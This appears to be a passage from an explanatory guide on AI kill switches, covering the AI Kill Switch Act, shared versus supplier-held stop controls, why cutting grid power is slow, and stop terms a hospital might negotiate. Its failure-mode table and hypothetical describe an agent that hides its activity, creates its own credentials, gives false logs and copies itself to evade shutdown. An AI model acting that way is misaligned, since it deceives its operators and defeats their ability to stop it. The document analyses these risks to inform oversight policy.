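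Other supporters put more weight on companies' ability to stop their own systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu cites a poll in which 86 per cent of American voters supported requiring this capability. That figure doesn't measure support for letting the government order a shutdown.

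Giving an outsider a stop control would reduce delay less than it might seem, because outsiders usually learn of a problem last. In September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a research model after staff had begun reviewing its internet access. A regulator with a switch could have acted faster only if someone had alerted it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have up to 15 days to report an incident. In a fast-moving emergency, a live alarm to the regulator would matter more than the switch.

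A company's unwillingness to stop its model is a better reason for outside control. The company loses money every hour its model is off, and a regulator doesn't. If the company understands the danger and refuses to act, a court-backed order can change its mind. An order does much less if the company has lost control of its own systems, since its staff may be unable to obey even if they want to. In that case, only a switch that works without them would help.

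### The case against

A shared switch is an attractive target. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the AI Kill Switch Act, treats the switch itself as the danger. The chip licence proposal also warned that its scheme carried risks, and Slashdot infers that criminals might attack the scheme if it were badly designed.

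A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally stop serving it already, so a legal duty to keep that ability gives attackers little new to misuse. A regulator's own switch, or a licence server for chips, adds more danger because it gives attackers a new system to attack.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same delivery robots and a thief has a 1 per cent chance per year of stealing any given switch. If each hospital has its own switch, thieves halt the robots in about two hospitals a year, at different times. If a regulator holds one switch for all of them, the average is still two a year, but all 200 hospitals lose their robots on the same day, about once a century. A hospital can borrow porters from its neighbours when only its own robots stop, but not when theirs have stopped too. The shared switch would probably also be more likely to be stolen, because attackers would try harder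 to get it.

A government might also use the power for political ends, such as punishing a company that has criticised it. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring that an incident has occurred, that the response is proportionate, and that Congress receives a report. But the Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred, and the two officials the Secretary must consult serve the same president. The Act's definition of loss of control also sets no minimum harm, so read literally it could cover a customer service agent that pursues a trivial goal its developer never intended. The court is the independent check, but the company's model may be off for weeks before the court rules.

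The third objection is that a stop may halt services people need. The Express Tribune reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Such software would probably fall below the cost and revenue thresholds of the AI Kill Switch Act. The hospital could still be harmed if it replaced its scheduler with one that relied on a large company's model over the internet. The company would have to notify users of a stop order only "to the extent practicable", so the pharmacy might not find out until orders stopped arriving.

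Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, say it is dangerously unclear who would trigger the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The federal bill is fairly clear about who would trigger it. When a shutdown would be justified under the bill depends on how strictly the Secretary and the courts interpret "loss of control".

A national switch also has limited reach. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported in September that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The headline's quotation refers to AI created in the United States. A British switch could cut off the use of such a system in Britain, but the system would keep running on servers abroad. An American switch has the same weakness against foreign systems and copies of a model that others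 have downloaded.

### Why cutting the electricity would be slow

When a company won't or can't stop its AI, cutting the power seems a simple last resort. Colgan and colleagues, writing for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it quickly within the law. They put it at the bottom of a list of responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

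| Response | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or the firm using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
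| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet companies | One missed connection is enough to keep the AI online |
| Cut the grid connection | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

In one example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space at a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs. The model's original developer can't shut the agent down because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the computers it runs on.

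The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the model, so the bill would not cover it. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer has no switch that can stop the agent.

Officials would first have to find the computers running the model. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the data centres used for training. Officials would then need a legal basis to act. The paper describes the courts as the realistic route if private firms don't act voluntarily, but a court order takes time.

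An agent may keep running after officials cut a data centre's grid power. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection continued on backup power. If a site has two days of fuel, the agent would stop two days after the cut, or later if someone delivers more fuel. Officials would do better to have someone inside switch off the right machines, which would also avoid cutting off the building's other customers.

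Cutting the power makes sense only if the agent can't move. Colgan and colleagues think it is unlikely to work if the agent can copy itself to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They also criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. This criticism partly applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which sets out the Secretary's decision in detail but relies on fines and lawsuits if the company fails to act.

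### When the manufacturer holds the switch

A manufacturer has practical reasons to want a stop control. If it learns that a brake part in its robots breaks in cold weather, it can use the control to halt every affected robot within minutes, while some customers might not read a warning email until the next day. It also knows the machine better than a regulator does.

But the manufacturer's interests differ from the hospital's. It might stop the robots over an unpaid bill, or to push customers towards a newer model. It may also go bankrupt, or receive an order from its home country's government.

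A hospital may have given its robot supplier a stop control without noticing. A supplier that can install software remotely can install a version that makes the robots stand still, whatever the contract says. The hospital can limit this risk by having its own technicians approve each update and install it on two robots first. It should also check what other connections the robots have, because a mobile data link that the supplier uses to diagnose faults would bypass the hospital's firewall.

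A manufacturer can also build a stop switch and leave control of it to the customer. MuleSoft, a business software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. According to Axios, MuleSoft says the stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Before relying on such a product, a buyer should test that claim and ask whether the seller's staff could give the same order.

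### Questions to ask before accepting an outside stop

The hospital might decide to let the supplier stop its robots, because a hidden fault could injure someone before its own staff understood the problem. Before signing, it should know who can trigger the stop, how the robots or staff verify the order, what it reaches and how it ends. The last column of this table shows the terms it might negotiate:

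| Question | AI Kill Switch Act | Chip licence | Supplier's stop at the hospital (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | The Secretary orders it; the company acts | The regulator, or anyone who controls the licence service | Either of two named engineers |
| How does the receiver verify it? | Not specified | Signed digital certificate | Signed command, then a call to the control room |
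| What does it reach? | One company's system and everyone who relies on it | Every chip that needs the licence | This hospital's 40 robots |
| How does it end? | No expiry date; the company can appeal | The regulator issues a new licence | After four hours, or earlier if two supervisors cancel it |

The named engineers need to be on the hospital's access list. The supplier should use a different key for each customer, although a thief who breaks into the place where it stores them would still get them all.

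The hospital can take a few minutes to verify a regulator's stop order, because the red buttons and the robots' own sensors are there to protect anyone in immediate danger. It should call back on a number it already has, and the regulator needs someone to answer that number even at 03:00. If the supplier sends a signed stop command, it is safer for the robots to stop before the hospital talks to the supplier.

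The hardest term to settle is who can cancel a stop. If the hospital can cancel any outside stop, the stop is useless when the hospital refuses to act, but if it can't, a mistaken or forged stop lasts until the outsider corrects it. The supplier's stop is meant to warn the hospital about faults, so two supervisors should be able to cancel it after checking the robots. A regulator's order exists partly to overrule the hospital, so a judge who can hear the case within hours should decide whether to cancel it. The order should also lapse unless the regulator renews it with reasons, so that a forgotten order doesn't hold up medicines for a week.

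The hospital's drills also have to include the supplier's stop, starting with a test on one robot in the workshop. Until that test succeeds, the stop's "last test" entry should read "Never", like the network contractor's.
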